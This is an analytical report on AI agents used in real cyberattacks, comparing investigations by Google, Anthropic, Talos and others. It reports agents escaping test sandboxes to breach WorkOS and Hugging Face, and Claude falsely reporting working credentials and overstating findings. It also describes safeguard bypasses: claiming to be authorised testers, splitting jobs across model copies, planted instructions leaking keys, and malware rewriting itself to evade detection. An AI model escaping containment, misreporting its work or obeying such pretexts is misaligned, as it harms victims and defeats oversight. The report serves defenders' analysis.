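These cases are good evidence that attackers can do more with the tools, but weaker evidence that novices can now do what experts did. The FBI says that people with minimal technical expertise can run complex operations with ARTEX, which is plausible given how the tool works. But two of the five users in the table are groups that investigators track as China-linked spies, and they probably had capable hackers already. The published accounts give little information about the skill of the other three.

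### How much the operators still do

Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) draws on what the security company saw inside attackers' consoles, the control panels from which they run the agents. It found that attackers could set a goal and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little human involvement. CrowdStrike, by contrast, saw a human operator steer Vapor Panda's agents at key decision points, even though the group reached an average of 18 organisations a day.

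Some of the best evidence of what ARTEX can do unsupervised comes from an accident. A security researcher was using it to measure AI models' abilities when an agent escaped its isolated test environment and broke into a sales application at WorkOS, a company that makes tools for software developers. The agent took customer data, which the researcher later deleted. WorkOS said the contact was unintended, so nobody had chosen the company as a target or guided the agent through the break-in.

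WorkOS admitted security failings that led to the breach, so it may have been easy for the agent. The case also involved one application and doesn't show that ARTEX could take over a well-defended network by itself. In some of the intrusions behind the FBI's alert, security software blocked the agents when they tried to move to the computers that control user accounts.

### Cairn, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI

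CISA names Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI alongside ARTEX in its alert, but doesn't say which attackers used which tool. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, reports that both state-sponsored groups and extortion gangs use such frameworks. Attackers can switch between them, so a defence that recognises only ARTEX will miss the others.

According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), the Russian security company Kaspersky found attackers using CyberStrikeAI against educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. After breaking in, the attackers used it to go from exploring a network to controlling all of it. Kaspersky's researchers wrote that the program planted on a victim's machine "ceases to be a simple tool" for carrying out an operator's commands.

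The Italian and Swiss governments' cybersecurity agencies warned about several of the same tools in late November. Italy's response team said that the agents could link minor weaknesses into complex attacks and write malicious code on the spot to get past defences. This seems to conflict with CISA's statement that the tools do not change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target, but both are probably right. Experts have long combined minor weaknesses, but it takes patience, and few attackers would spend a week doing it to a small target such as a county library.

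Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, thinks the main danger is that agents widen the range of organisations that get an attacker's attention. As Zorz summarises the argument, skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Agents make it practical to examine an ordinary organisation's old websites, forgotten subdomains and home-made applications, so obscurity no longer protects it. The FBI likewise says that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and staff apps.

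### Why the tools are noisy

For now, these tools give up stealth for speed, according to Zorz, who cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. An agent tends to try every available technique straight away, while a careful human intruder tries a few, waits and imitates normal activity.

The agents often leave traces that are easy to see. In the activity the FBI describes, agents sent more than 500 requests to guess the names of website folders, and listed over 110,000 user accounts, computers and other entries in a company's directory. They also ran tests, less than a second apart, to find out what stolen credentials could do. CISA tells defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic as well.

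An agent's noisy activity helps defenders only if they are monitoring for it. WorkOS was slow to detect the requests that took its data, even though the agent belonged to a researcher who had no reason to hide it. When a theft takes five minutes, even an alert raised during it may come too late to stop it.

The tools may become harder to detect, because agents don't have to send requests quickly. An agent that sends 500 requests in a minute makes about eight a second, which almost any monitoring system could flag. Spread over three and a half days, the same requests would arrive about ten minutes apart and could pass for ordinary visits. The code is open, so an attacker could add the delay or tell the agents to be careful.

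Slowing down to avoid detection would be a much bigger disadvantage for a human intruder than for an agent, which can wait indefinitely and work on other targets in the meantime. An operator running 200 attacks at once, each taking 30 hours instead of three, would still finish all of them in 30 hours. But each victim would have ten times as long to notice the attack. Attackers will probably slow down only when a target seems to be watching for intrusions.

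Some attackers are also careless about their own security. Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were still running and reachable from the internet. Researchers can look inside such systems, as GTIG did with Recon, and learn who the attackers are targeting.

### Whether developers should publish them

Security teams want these tools to test their own defences before an attacker does, as TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) explains. Free tools matter most to organisations that can't afford a professional tester, such as some schools. Open code also lets users check that a program contains nothing malicious before they run it on their own network. After the accidental breach, WorkOS itself began using ARTEX to look for weaknesses.

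The developers say they meant the tools only for authorised testing. CyberStrikeAI's GitHub page carried the warning "Use CyberStrikeAI only on systems you own or are explicitly authorized to test", and ARTEX's developer said it was for testing within defined limits.

The argument against publishing hacking agents is that attackers can benefit sooner than defenders. A school has to hear about the tool, find someone to run it and repair every serious weakness it reports, while an attacker needs only one weakness and doesn't need permission. Attackers began using ARTEX within weeks of its release, before most defenders had heard of it.

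Published code is also very hard to withdraw. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News, gives a count of 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles between 1 June and 24 November. About nine in ten of these (7,596) first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the code. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers, many of whom probably installed it because of news coverage of the attacks. The number of attackers may therefore have grown much less than the number of consoles, but the tool clearly kept spreading after the withdrawal.

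ThreatBook, a security company that acquired CyberStrikeAI in September, removed the tool's free version on 26 November because attackers were using it. The company now offers a closed version to "verified enterprises only". This keeps new features from anonymous users, but it may also exclude the school, and ThreatBook has a commercial reason to prefer customers to free users. Independent copies of the old version are still online.

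Defenders of open publication can also argue that attackers would build their own tools anyway, as the operator of exploit_agent apparently did. That is true of capable groups, and AI coding assistants keep making such tools easier to build. It is less true of the inexperienced attackers whom the FBI expects these tools to help most, and who might not attack at all without a ready-made framework.

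ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI are already public, but on balance, developers would do better to give new frameworks to verified testers first, with free access for schools, charities and other small organisations, and publish them later. A few months' head start would not stop a state-backed group, but it would let defenders find and fix some weaknesses before everyone else could look.

### The protective advice

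CISA refers readers to Google and Mandiant's October post, which has detailed guidance for companies. CISA's own advice is mostly familiar. The agency recommends that organisations take unnecessary systems off the internet, install updates promptly, use login checks that resist phishing, give each account only the access it needs and divide networks so that one break-in doesn't expose everything. The FBI aims its advice particularly at organisations with customer portals, cloud services and systems shared with suppliers.

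Roth goes further and recommends "defensive minimalism", which means removing every feature and connection that people don't need for their jobs. The library could delete the unused timetable login instead of monitoring it. This is easier than it sounds for a small organisation, but a hospital with thousands of old systems would struggle to work out which ones it could do without.

The newer advice concerns who may act, and how fast. Roth points out that a company can receive an alert in seconds and still take an hour to decide whether to shut down an important system. CISA therefore recommends naming in advance the people who can carry out containment steps that the organisation has already approved and tested. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI's December notice calls for automatic containment but human approval of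 payments. This makes sense because an organisation can reconnect a server it cut off by mistake but may never recover money sent to a thief.

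## Case reports from other investigators

Other companies have also caught attackers using AI agents. Anthropic can read its Claude logs, and several security companies have found attackers' files on servers left open to the internet. This evidence comes from outside Gemini's logs and Mandiant's clients, so it can show whether the shift GTIG described was also happening elsewhere.

### GTG-1002 and its human approvals

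In mid-September 2025, a year before GTIG's report, Anthropic detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group was using Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer, to target about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

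The operators built a framework that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. One copy might scan a network while another tested a password, and each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences.

After a person entered a target, Claude mapped its systems, looked for a weakness and wrote code to exploit it. A person had to approve the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen credentials on other machines and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours on a break-in, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours searching a database and sorting the contents by their intelligence value, and the operator worked for five to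 twenty minutes.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It doesn't say what it counted as a unit of work, and "tactical" excludes choosing the victims. An operator who approves one attack after Claude has sent 5,000 requests has done very little of the work but made the most important decision. Because a human was involved, GTG-1002's attacks were not fully autonomous.

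Anthropic also treats the pace of the requests, several a second at the peak, as proof that Claude was working autonomously, although a script can send requests just as fast. Anthropic's logs, which record what the operators asked for and how Claude responded, are stronger evidence, but outsiders can't read them.

The published report names no victims and lists no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as addresses and file fingerprints that other companies could use to look for the same attacker in their own networks. Security researchers rightly criticised the omission, since nobody else could confirm the intrusions or the link to China without those traces. Anthropic did publish them for several of the newer cases in its September 2026 report.

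Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic's admission is fairly credible because it makes Claude look unreliable, although it also makes the misuse look less dangerous.

### The intrusion into Taiwan's government systems

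On 13 August 2026, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an attack on government systems, carried out mostly by AI agents. Tenable, which sells software for finding security weaknesses, dates the attack to 1–4 July 2026. The attack can't have happened in July 2025, because the attacker used OpenClaw, which first appeared in November 2025 under another name.

The company Dream Security analysed the main evidence, a 160-megabyte archive from the operation. The operator had combined OpenClaw with Hermes Agent, another free program for running AI agents, and added software that coordinated up to eight agents at once. The attack came in 12 waves.

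The agents started from a single government portal. Sites like this publish technical details of their sign-in systems so that other programs can connect to them, and the agents used those details to find 21 connected systems. They guessed passwords based on employees' identifiers, solved the puzzles meant to keep software out, and got into 85 accounts. They took more than 2,564 personnel records. Tenable says the operation went on to "reach" the national nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies, a word that could mean anything from a scan to a break-in.

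The agents followed a link in the portal's code to the developers' guide for the national sign-in system, downloaded two sample projects and searched them for flaws. Dream Security regarded this as a fully autonomous decision. None of the flaws the agents found in the projects led to a confirmed break-in. They got in through other weaknesses, which a standard security test would have found.

Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, pointed out that people had still chosen the targets, set the objectives, assembled the framework and reportedly persuaded the model that the attack was an authorised test. He and Tenable both call the operation "near-autonomous". Tenable also describes the "authorised test" story as a novel technique, but GTG-1002 had used much the same story on Claude ten months earlier.

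The link to China comes only from Dream Security's work. The operator's own messages were in Simplified Chinese, which is standard in mainland China but also in Singapore, and the targets matched China's known interests. Tenable thinks the operator is slightly more likely to be a contractor close to the state or a patriotic hacker than the state itself. The Taiwanese ministry didn't publicly blame any country.

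### DeepSeek for reasoning, Claude Code for action

In June 2026, the security company Hunt.io discovered 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code, attack scripts and the operators' logs. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers took employees' data from a Thai government system and broke into an Afghan system for citizens' complaints, exposing credentials and code. They also attacked a chemical manufacturer and a telecoms firm in Taiwan, and stole website administrators' credentials through a payment platform. In the United States, they had only carried out reconnaissance.

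According to Deepwatch, a company that monitors its clients' networks for intruders, the attackers used the Chinese model DeepSeek-v4-pro to study targets, think of ways past defences and rewrite attack scripts that had failed. They then used Claude Code to run commands on the compromised machines and build fake login pages to collect passwords.

Deepwatch argues that this split let the attackers get around the safeguards of Western models. The split can't have been enough by itself, because they also had to tell Claude that it was working for an authorised tester. But it would have kept DeepSeek's reasoning out of Claude's logs. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes another China-linked group running ARTEX with a similar pair, DeepSeek and a second commercial model.

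It is unclear how much the operators did themselves. Deepwatch writes that Claude "reportedly" acted as an autonomous agent on victims' machines. SC Media mentions only reasoning about defences, reworking exploits and making phishing pages, which a person could do by asking a chatbot one question at a time. The confidence in the attribution is also hard to interpret, because Deepwatch says that analysts attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to "suspected" Chinese state-sponsored operators.

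### Spies, extortionists and a hacktivist in Claude's logs

By September 2026, Anthropic had found that every kind of attacker it investigated was running operations like GTG-1002. Its report for that month describes five groups of hackers, and Anthropic says it disrupted all of them.

| Operator | What the agents did | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, linked to Russian espionage | Set up phishing sites, sent emails, rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Made the targeting decisions, refined the agents' instructions | More than 20 organisations targeted, and over 300,000 identity records stolen from a North African authority |
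| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking | Looked for unknown software flaws, mapped foreign governments' networks | Built the workflows, carried out some break-ins by hand | About 50 organisations targeted, with students' and citizens' records taken |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective | Explored networks, wrote and ran scripts, copied data | Set broad goals, demanded payment | Data taken from about 200 customers of one software provider |
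| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Tested websites for weaknesses and exploited them | Set the scope for each target | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
| GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist | Scouted sites, reviewed code, collected data | Chose political targets, published stolen data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

GTG-20006 had agents check whether security products were detecting its malware. If one was, the agents modified the malware and tested it again until nothing detected it. None of Google's cases includes this use of agents. Security products recognise malware they have seen before, so a spy whose program is detected has to disguise it again, which used to take a programmer's time. Anthropic says that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now adapt faster than defenders can respond.

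Some of the ShinyHunters cases resemble the six-hour theft Google described. One affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. Another copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says agents did nearly all the work. The hackers often didn't understand the systems they had entered. They told the model what they wanted and left it to find the data.

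Not everything in these cases needed an agent. A French-speaking affiliate used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys that programmers had left in them. The machines repeated the same steps for every app, so this was closer to a script than an agent, even if Claude helped write it. GTG-10007 had 13 agents collecting documents on a schedule without human involvement, but the documents were public, so downloading them wasn't an intrusion.

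The criminal GTG-50020 shows how attackers can use stolen AI access to carry out further attacks. It planted instructions in the system that one AI company used to test models, which made the system reveal the company's keys to several AI services. GTG-50020 then used those keys to run its attacks. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach its main target, an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed.

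Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it says they aren't typical of misuse. It also warns against equating autonomy with harm. In several of the most serious break-ins in its report, a person directed every step.

### UAT-10147 and the success rate of mass scanning

Google and Anthropic report much more about what attackers attempted than about how often they succeeded. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the networking company Cisco, has better figures on this for UAT-10147, a Chinese-speaking criminal group that breaks into web servers and makes money by manipulating search results.

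In August 2026, Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 Chinese-speaking adversary integrates agentic AI into post-compromise operations* described AI-generated playbooks, attack scripts and troubleshooting that supported real intrusions. The group used PentestGPT, a free penetration-testing agent. According to a Japanese summary, Eatransform's *中国語圏ハッカー集団UAT-10147、AIで攻撃を全工程自動化* (2026), in one case PentestGPT helped the group break into a website and collect information about the machine. The group also had DeepAudit, an AI tool that searches for flaws, but Talos found no evidence that the group had exploited any flaws DeepAudit found on victims' systems. The group may have been checking its own servers for holes that rival criminals could use.

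Talos' newsletter was impressed. In it, Baccio, in *Is cyber missing the marque*, wrote that attackers could now scale complex attacks with "ruthless efficiency".

In *Countering AI with AI*, published on 3 December, Chen (2026) examined 6,360 files from a server that the group had left exposed. The files listed 656,857 targets, many of them in the Asia-Pacific region, and included logs of the results of the group's exploits. Chen found extensive scanning but only limited evidence of successful break-ins.

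ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* reports that the group used one exploit to run commands on 24 of 13,028 servers that used a website-management program called CyberPanel, or about one in 540. A second exploit worked on 18 servers. A third, which the group had modified with AI, got past the login on 19 hosts, and the logs show full control of six. All three flaws had published fixes. Attempts against a dozen WordPress plugins and several other programs reached far more systems but produced few confirmed break-ins.

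If none of these victims overlap, the three exploits worked on 61 machines, fewer than one in 10,000 of the listed targets. The success rate among machines the group actually attacked may be higher, because it may only have scanned many of the others. The low figure also doesn't show that AI failed to help, since mass scanning has always had a low success rate and nobody knows how many servers the group would have broken into with the same effort and no AI.

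The group made a more determined attempt on a Vietnamese government server that hosted maps. It downloaded two files that revealed usernames, then used those names to guess passwords. It also spent ten days trying to crack a 512-bit encryption key and failed. An expert would probably have succeeded, since researchers first broke a key of that length in 1999, but access to AI apparently didn't make up for the group's lack of expertise.

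Most of Talos' evidence is of code that AI probably wrote, not of agents carrying out attacks. Chen counts 209 files with strong signs of AI authorship, about 3% of the total, while the rest were mixed, inconclusive or only potentially AI-assisted. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 deploys SPECTRE, a cross-platform implant with Linux rootkit and BYOVD capabilities* explains how Talos made this kind of judgement about a rootkit, a program that hides malware deep inside a computer's operating system. The code opens with what looks like a product description, its comments explain basics that an expert would already know, and it includes three labelled methods for a job where a programmer would pick one. Talos concludes with medium confidence that people and AI wrote it together. That is reasonable, though code adapted from an online tutorial could have some of the same features.

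Talos also used language models in its own investigation. The models summarised scripts, matched them to logs and reconstructed timelines well, but judgements about the group's intentions, or about which files AI had written, needed much more human checking. The count of 209 is therefore one of the less certain figures in the report, while the break-in counts come from the attackers' logs.

### An error fixed in 31 seconds

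Google gave no example of an error that the agents in its six-hour case fixed. The security company Sysdig recorded such a fix in an attack by a threat actor called JADEPUFFER. According to Tenable, JADEPUFFER's agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, then tried and failed to insert a credential into the victim's system. The agent identified that a piece of software it relied on was missing and sent corrected commands within 31 seconds.

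A script could have done this only if its author had expected the fault, and a person would have struggled to write a multi-step correction in half a minute. The episode is therefore some of the best public evidence of an agent overcoming an obstacle during a real attack.

JADEPUFFER went on to extort the victim over its database. Tenable doesn't say how much of the work the people behind it did, whether they chose this victim or whether anyone paid. Tenable calls JADEPUFFER the first documented agentic threat actor, but GTG-1002 was arguably first.

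### Where knaithe's agent got stuck

On 30 July 2026, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, described a Chinese-speaking hacker known as knaithe or KnYuan, who probably works alone from the city of Zhuhai. The hacker's misconfigured copy of Hermes Agent exposed the whole workspace to the internet, including target lists, passwords for AI services and logs of the agent's sessions.

Deepwatch describes one complete cycle from the material. The hacker had turned off the setting that makes the agent ask for permission, and started it with a message on Telegram. The agent, running on a DeepSeek model, first attacked servers that used Langflow. This failed because the servers weren't set up the way the exploit needed. The agent then searched for more valuable targets, chose another program called n8n, and downloaded published attack code for it, but couldn't get past n8n's login requirements.

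At that point the hacker took over and attacked different systems by hand, with better results. Tenable describes confirmed data theft from three Citrix NetScaler devices, which companies use to manage remote access, and control of 11 servers running Marimo, a data analysis program. The hacker collected cloud credentials from the Marimo servers and installed a backdoor on them.

The agent acted on its own when it abandoned a failed plan and thought of another, but the confirmed successes were the hacker's. Poireault (2026) appears to cover the same person, and its headline, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, could easily lead readers to think the successes were the agent's.

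Tenable sees the case as confirmation that the barrier to this kind of attack is collapsing because, in its view, one person built tools comparable to those used in Taiwan. But the agents used in Taiwan got into 85 accounts, whereas knaithe's couldn't get past a login page. The targets may explain the difference, since the accounts in Taiwan had weak passwords.

Deepwatch thinks the AI still helped by gathering intelligence for the manual attacks. The hacker also ran software that collected news of software flaws, had DeepSeek rate how easy each one would be to exploit, and sent alerts by Telegram. This may have saved more time than the agent's failed attacks did. Reading 60 announcements a day at five minutes each takes five hours, and only two or three of the flaws may be worth pursuing.

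Other lone operators may have gone further. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes one person who used 12 agents to target organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services.

### Whether beginners can now do experts' work

Anthropic concludes from its cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but Talos disagrees. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) is based on logs of attackers' conversations with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which Talos collected from the attackers' own computers. Beginners produced malicious programs that technically worked but did little, and they couldn't improve them. Skilled users got far more out of the same models.

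Talos' evidence is probably a better guide to ordinary attackers than Anthropic's, because Anthropic selected its most notable cases and a beginner who got nowhere would not be among them. Some of the people in Anthropic's report were hardly beginners. GTG-10007 included two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. But Talos' logs come only from people careless enough to let a security company obtain them, and these people may be less skilled than most attackers.

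AI may have made beginners more dangerous without making them as capable as experts. Anthropic found that an affiliate of ShinyHunters who doesn't understand a victim's network can still steal from it with an agent's help, and Talos found that an expert with the same agent can do more.

The investigators give similar accounts of how attackers got past models' safeguards. Biasini reports that most attackers told the model they were allowed to do what they were asking, and it complied. GTG-1002, the operator in Taiwan and the group using DeepSeek with Claude all made similar claims. One attacker whose request was refused switched to a model without such restrictions. In another case, a model objected to helping someone who knocked websites offline, but only after it had built the tools.

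### Why the Hugging Face breach is different

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face belongs in a separate category because no hacker directed it. As Biasini recounts, OpenAI's models were taking part in an approved evaluation for which the company had deliberately relaxed their safeguards. The models escaped the test environment, found and combined real software flaws, and broke into Hugging Face's live systems to reach their assigned objective. The breach is strong evidence of what agents can do, arguably stronger than anything in the criminal cases, because nobody helped them. But it isn't evidence of whether criminals or spies had adopted agents. Tenable's cluster of seven "agentic" incidents includes an escape from a test environment, apparently this one, so the seven shouldn't all be counted as attacks by hackers.

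### Where the cases agree with Google's, and where they clash

Across these cases, agents generally scan, test credentials, rewrite failed code and sort through what they find, while people choose the targets and decide what to do with the results. Investigators agree that the techniques are familiar. Anthropic lists stolen credentials, unpatched devices and phishing, and Tenable calls the agents' contribution "additive, not transformative". The ShinyHunters and JADEPUFFER cases make Google's account of the six-hour theft easier to believe.

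This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of reports suggests, because Hunt.io, Talos and Unit 42 all worked from material that attackers had left exposed, as GTIG did with Recon and exploit_agent. Their cases therefore also leave out careful attackers, who may use agents differently or not at all.

The accounts conflict most clearly on timing. GTIG presented the move from prompting to agents as a development of spring 2026, but GTG-1002 was already running agents inside victims' networks in September 2025. The most likely explanation is that the group used Claude while Google was monitoring Gemini. GTIG's account is therefore better evidence of when Google saw the change than of when it happened.

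The cases also differ on who was ahead in using agents. In GTIG's September report, a suspected criminal was ahead of the China-linked groups. In other investigators' cases, groups with suspected state links, including GTG-1002 and the Russian GTG-20006, were already using agents in live operations. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike and Kaspersky both found China-linked hackers using ready-made attack platforms. US officials believe that intruders used ARTEX against systems at the CIA and the FBI, according to *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026). State-backed groups could evidently do more than Google's logs showed.

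In September, GTIG said it had seen no autonomous system find and exploit zero-days in real attacks. Anthropic reported a case the same month that comes close. It said GTG-10007's agents had studied network devices around the clock and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. The group tested exploits on its own copies of the devices, and separately tried to break into devices of the same kind belonging to several governments. Anthropic doesn't say whether the group used the new flaws in those attempts, or whether any attempt succeeded. If agents did use them without a person stepping in, the kind of system GTIG had not yet seen already existed.

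With Claude's help, the hacktivist GTG-50029 wrote and debugged an exploit for a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress and used it to gain access to at least four victims' websites. The exploit was developed in a session with Claude, so this was a person working with an AI rather than an autonomous pipeline.

Google describes attack frameworks as noisy. UAT-10147's mass scanning fits that description, but GTG-20006's activity does not, because its agents worked specifically to keep its malware hidden.

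## Google's reports compared, January 2025 to November 2026

Other investigators' cases suggest that hackers were using agents well before Google noticed. Google's own reports can also be compared with each other, because the same group described attackers' use of AI six times between January 2025 and November 2026. If attackers changed what they do, the later reports should describe activity that Google had earlier said it hadn't seen.

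The first of the six reports, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, came out in January 2025. The first tracker followed in November 2025, and four more appeared over the next year.

### Faster work, but no new abilities

In January 2025, GTIG described groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea using language models. Google has since said that the uses it sees most consistently among state-backed groups are writing code, gathering information about targets, reading up on known software flaws and getting help after a break-in.

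Google concluded that these attackers had become more productive but had gained no new capabilities. For example, a spy who translates deceptive emails in two minutes each instead of an hour can send more of them, but they are still the same kind of email.

"Novel" seems to have meant new to everyone. Mandiant's review of 2025 adds that less skilled attackers used AI to fill gaps in their technical knowledge. Someone who can now write a working program for the first time has gained a new ability, even if thousands of others already had it.

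### Malware that asks a model for code

By November 2025, Google had dropped that conclusion. It wrote that attackers were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations" and called this a new operational phase. The malware contacted a language model while running. Malware that gets new code from a model can look different each time, which makes it harder for security products to recognise.

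PROMPTFLUX, which GTIG found in early June 2025, was an attempt at this. One version told Gemini to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour so that antivirus software would not recognise it. But the developer had disabled the self-update function in at least one version, and Google saw no sign that PROMPTFLUX could compromise a victim. Google could also cut off its access to Gemini, which it relied on.

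In June 2025, GTIG identified APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program posed as an image generator. While it led the victim through the steps of making a picture, it prompted a model hosted on Hugging Face to generate commands for collecting details of the computer and copying the victim's documents. It ran those commands and sent the results to the attackers.

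PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware Google had seen query a model in a live operation, but it was not an agent. It ran the model's commands without checking them, and Google doesn't describe it sending the results back, so the model apparently could not change its approach in response. Mandiant's review of 2025 describes malware of this kind as receiving guidance based on its environment, which fits PROMPTSTEAL poorly. A programmer could have written the same few commands into the malware in advance. The main benefit of using a model was keeping them out of the program, where a security product might have recognised them.

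The November 2025 edition listed five programs, marking PROMPTFLUX and the ransomware PROMPTLOCK as experimental and the other three as observed in operations. One of those three, FRUITSHELL, contained text meant to get past AI security scanners, as TeamPCP's malware did the following spring, but Google doesn't describe FRUITSHELL querying an AI model. Another, QUIETVAULT, stole developers' access tokens and then used AI tools already on the victim's computer to search for more secrets.

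The claim of a "new operational phase" therefore depended on two programs that had used a model in real attacks, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT. In a short announcement on the same day, Google (2025) wrote that attackers were "experimenting with" AI-enabled operations, which was fairer than "deploying" because two of the five programs were still at the test stage.

### Interest in agents

The February 2026 edition had the least dramatic findings of the trackers. Google wrote that it had not seen state-backed groups or influence campaigns achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle* also reported that the research revealed no paradigm-shifting uses of AI.

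Agents appeared mostly as something attackers wanted. APT31, a group based in China, posed as a security expert and had Gemini draw up plans for testing specific American targets. In one case it said it was testing Hexstrike, the free hacking agent. Another China-based group, UNC795, used Gemini to create an AI tool for checking code. In *New report on AI threats*, Hultquist listed experiments with agents among the most concerning developments GTIG had seen.

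Google added that it had "not yet seen evidence of these capabilities being used in the wild". The remark follows a mention of AutoGPT, a tool advertised as a way to create agents, so Google may have meant only that tool. If it meant agents in general, the remark covers only what Google itself had seen. Anthropic had already published its account of GTG-1002, whose agents broke into several organisations, and MSSP Alert had compared that case with Google's research in late 2025.

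The new malware in this edition was HONESTCUE, which GTIG first observed in September 2025. It prompted Gemini to write code, then ran that code in memory to download and start a second malicious program. This left no copy of Gemini's code on the disk for investigators to find.

HONESTCUE also shows why an AI company can struggle to spot misuse in its logs. Google wrote that the request HONESTCUE sent to Gemini was not malicious in itself and would probably look harmless to anyone who didn't know it came from malware. Many legitimate programs also download and run files.

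GTIG thought that one person or a small group with modest skills had written HONESTCUE and was still testing the idea. A single user had submitted the samples to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products, and each sample differed slightly from the last. It looks like someone was adjusting the program until the antivirus products stopped detecting it.

The best-supported case in the February edition is that of UNC6418, an unidentified group, because Google could match the questions in its logs to an attack. The group used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, GTIG saw it target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The case involved neither agents nor malware.

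### A zero-day with an invented severity score

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed someone had developed with AI. Several well-known cybercriminals were planning to use it against many targets. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular free, web-based tool for managing computer systems. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks this may have stopped the attack before it began.

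Google found its evidence in the script's code, which contained many textbook-style explanations, detailed help menus, very tidy formatting and a made-up severity score for the flaw. Security specialists normally score a flaw after somebody reports it, and a criminal has no obvious reason to invent a score for one that is still secret. A language model trained on thousands of published exploits might add a score by imitating them.

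GTIG had high confidence that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it did not believe that the model was Gemini. The clues are much better evidence that AI helped write the exploit than that it helped find the flaw. A person could have found the flaw and then had a chatbot write the tidy script, with its invented score.

Google relied more on the type of flaw as evidence that AI had discovered it. The flaw in the web tool was a mistaken built-in exception, like a gym door that requires a card and a code but is set to skip the code for anyone coming from the staff car park. A test for broken locks would find nothing, because the lock works as it was set up, but someone who read the instructions and understood their purpose would see the mistake. Google argues that language models are good at finding such flaws and that older automated tools are not. That makes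 AI discovery plausible, but human experts find these flaws too.

The exploit was also less powerful than "zero-day" might suggest, because it bypassed only the second login check and an attacker still needed a valid username and password. In its summary, Google referred to a threat actor "using" the exploit, but in the next sentence it wrote that the attacker "planned to use it". Google named no victim.

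### A model that operates a phone

The May edition also covered PROMPTSPY, Android malware that the security company ESET had discovered. It used a phone's accessibility features, which exist to help disabled people, to list the buttons and text on the screen with their positions. It sent the list and a goal to Gemini, which returned an action, such as a tap or a swipe at a particular point. PROMPTSPY then carried out the action.

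ESET's discovery had drawn attention to one use of this method, pinning the malicious app in the phone's list of recent apps to keep it running. Menus differ between phones, so a script that always tapped the same point would often miss the right button, whereas a model can look for it.

GTIG found that the malware supplied the goal separately from the program's main instructions, so its developers probably intended to give the model other jobs as well. PROMPTSPY also had two features that did not need a model. It could record a victim's PIN or unlock pattern for later use, and it put an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button so that pressing it did nothing.

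PROMPTSPY was closer to being an agent than PROMPTSTEAL. PROMPTSTEAL requested commands without showing the model the victim's computer, while PROMPTSPY showed Gemini the current screen and let it choose the next move. If it did this after every tap, it would fully be an agent. Its design is better documented than any harm it did, because Google doesn't say how many phones were infected and found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its Play store.

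Three of these four programs, PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY, called Google's own model, Gemini. Google was in an unusually good position to investigate and disable those three, so malware that calls another company's model may be more common than it appears from the trackers.

### The maturity timeline and Stage 5

Agents became central to Google's reporting in September 2026, with the six-hour theft of credentials as the lead case. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Google's research described an incremental shift rather than a sudden jump to fully autonomous attacks. Ten weeks later, according to Otto, Google called the latest change a critical inflection point.

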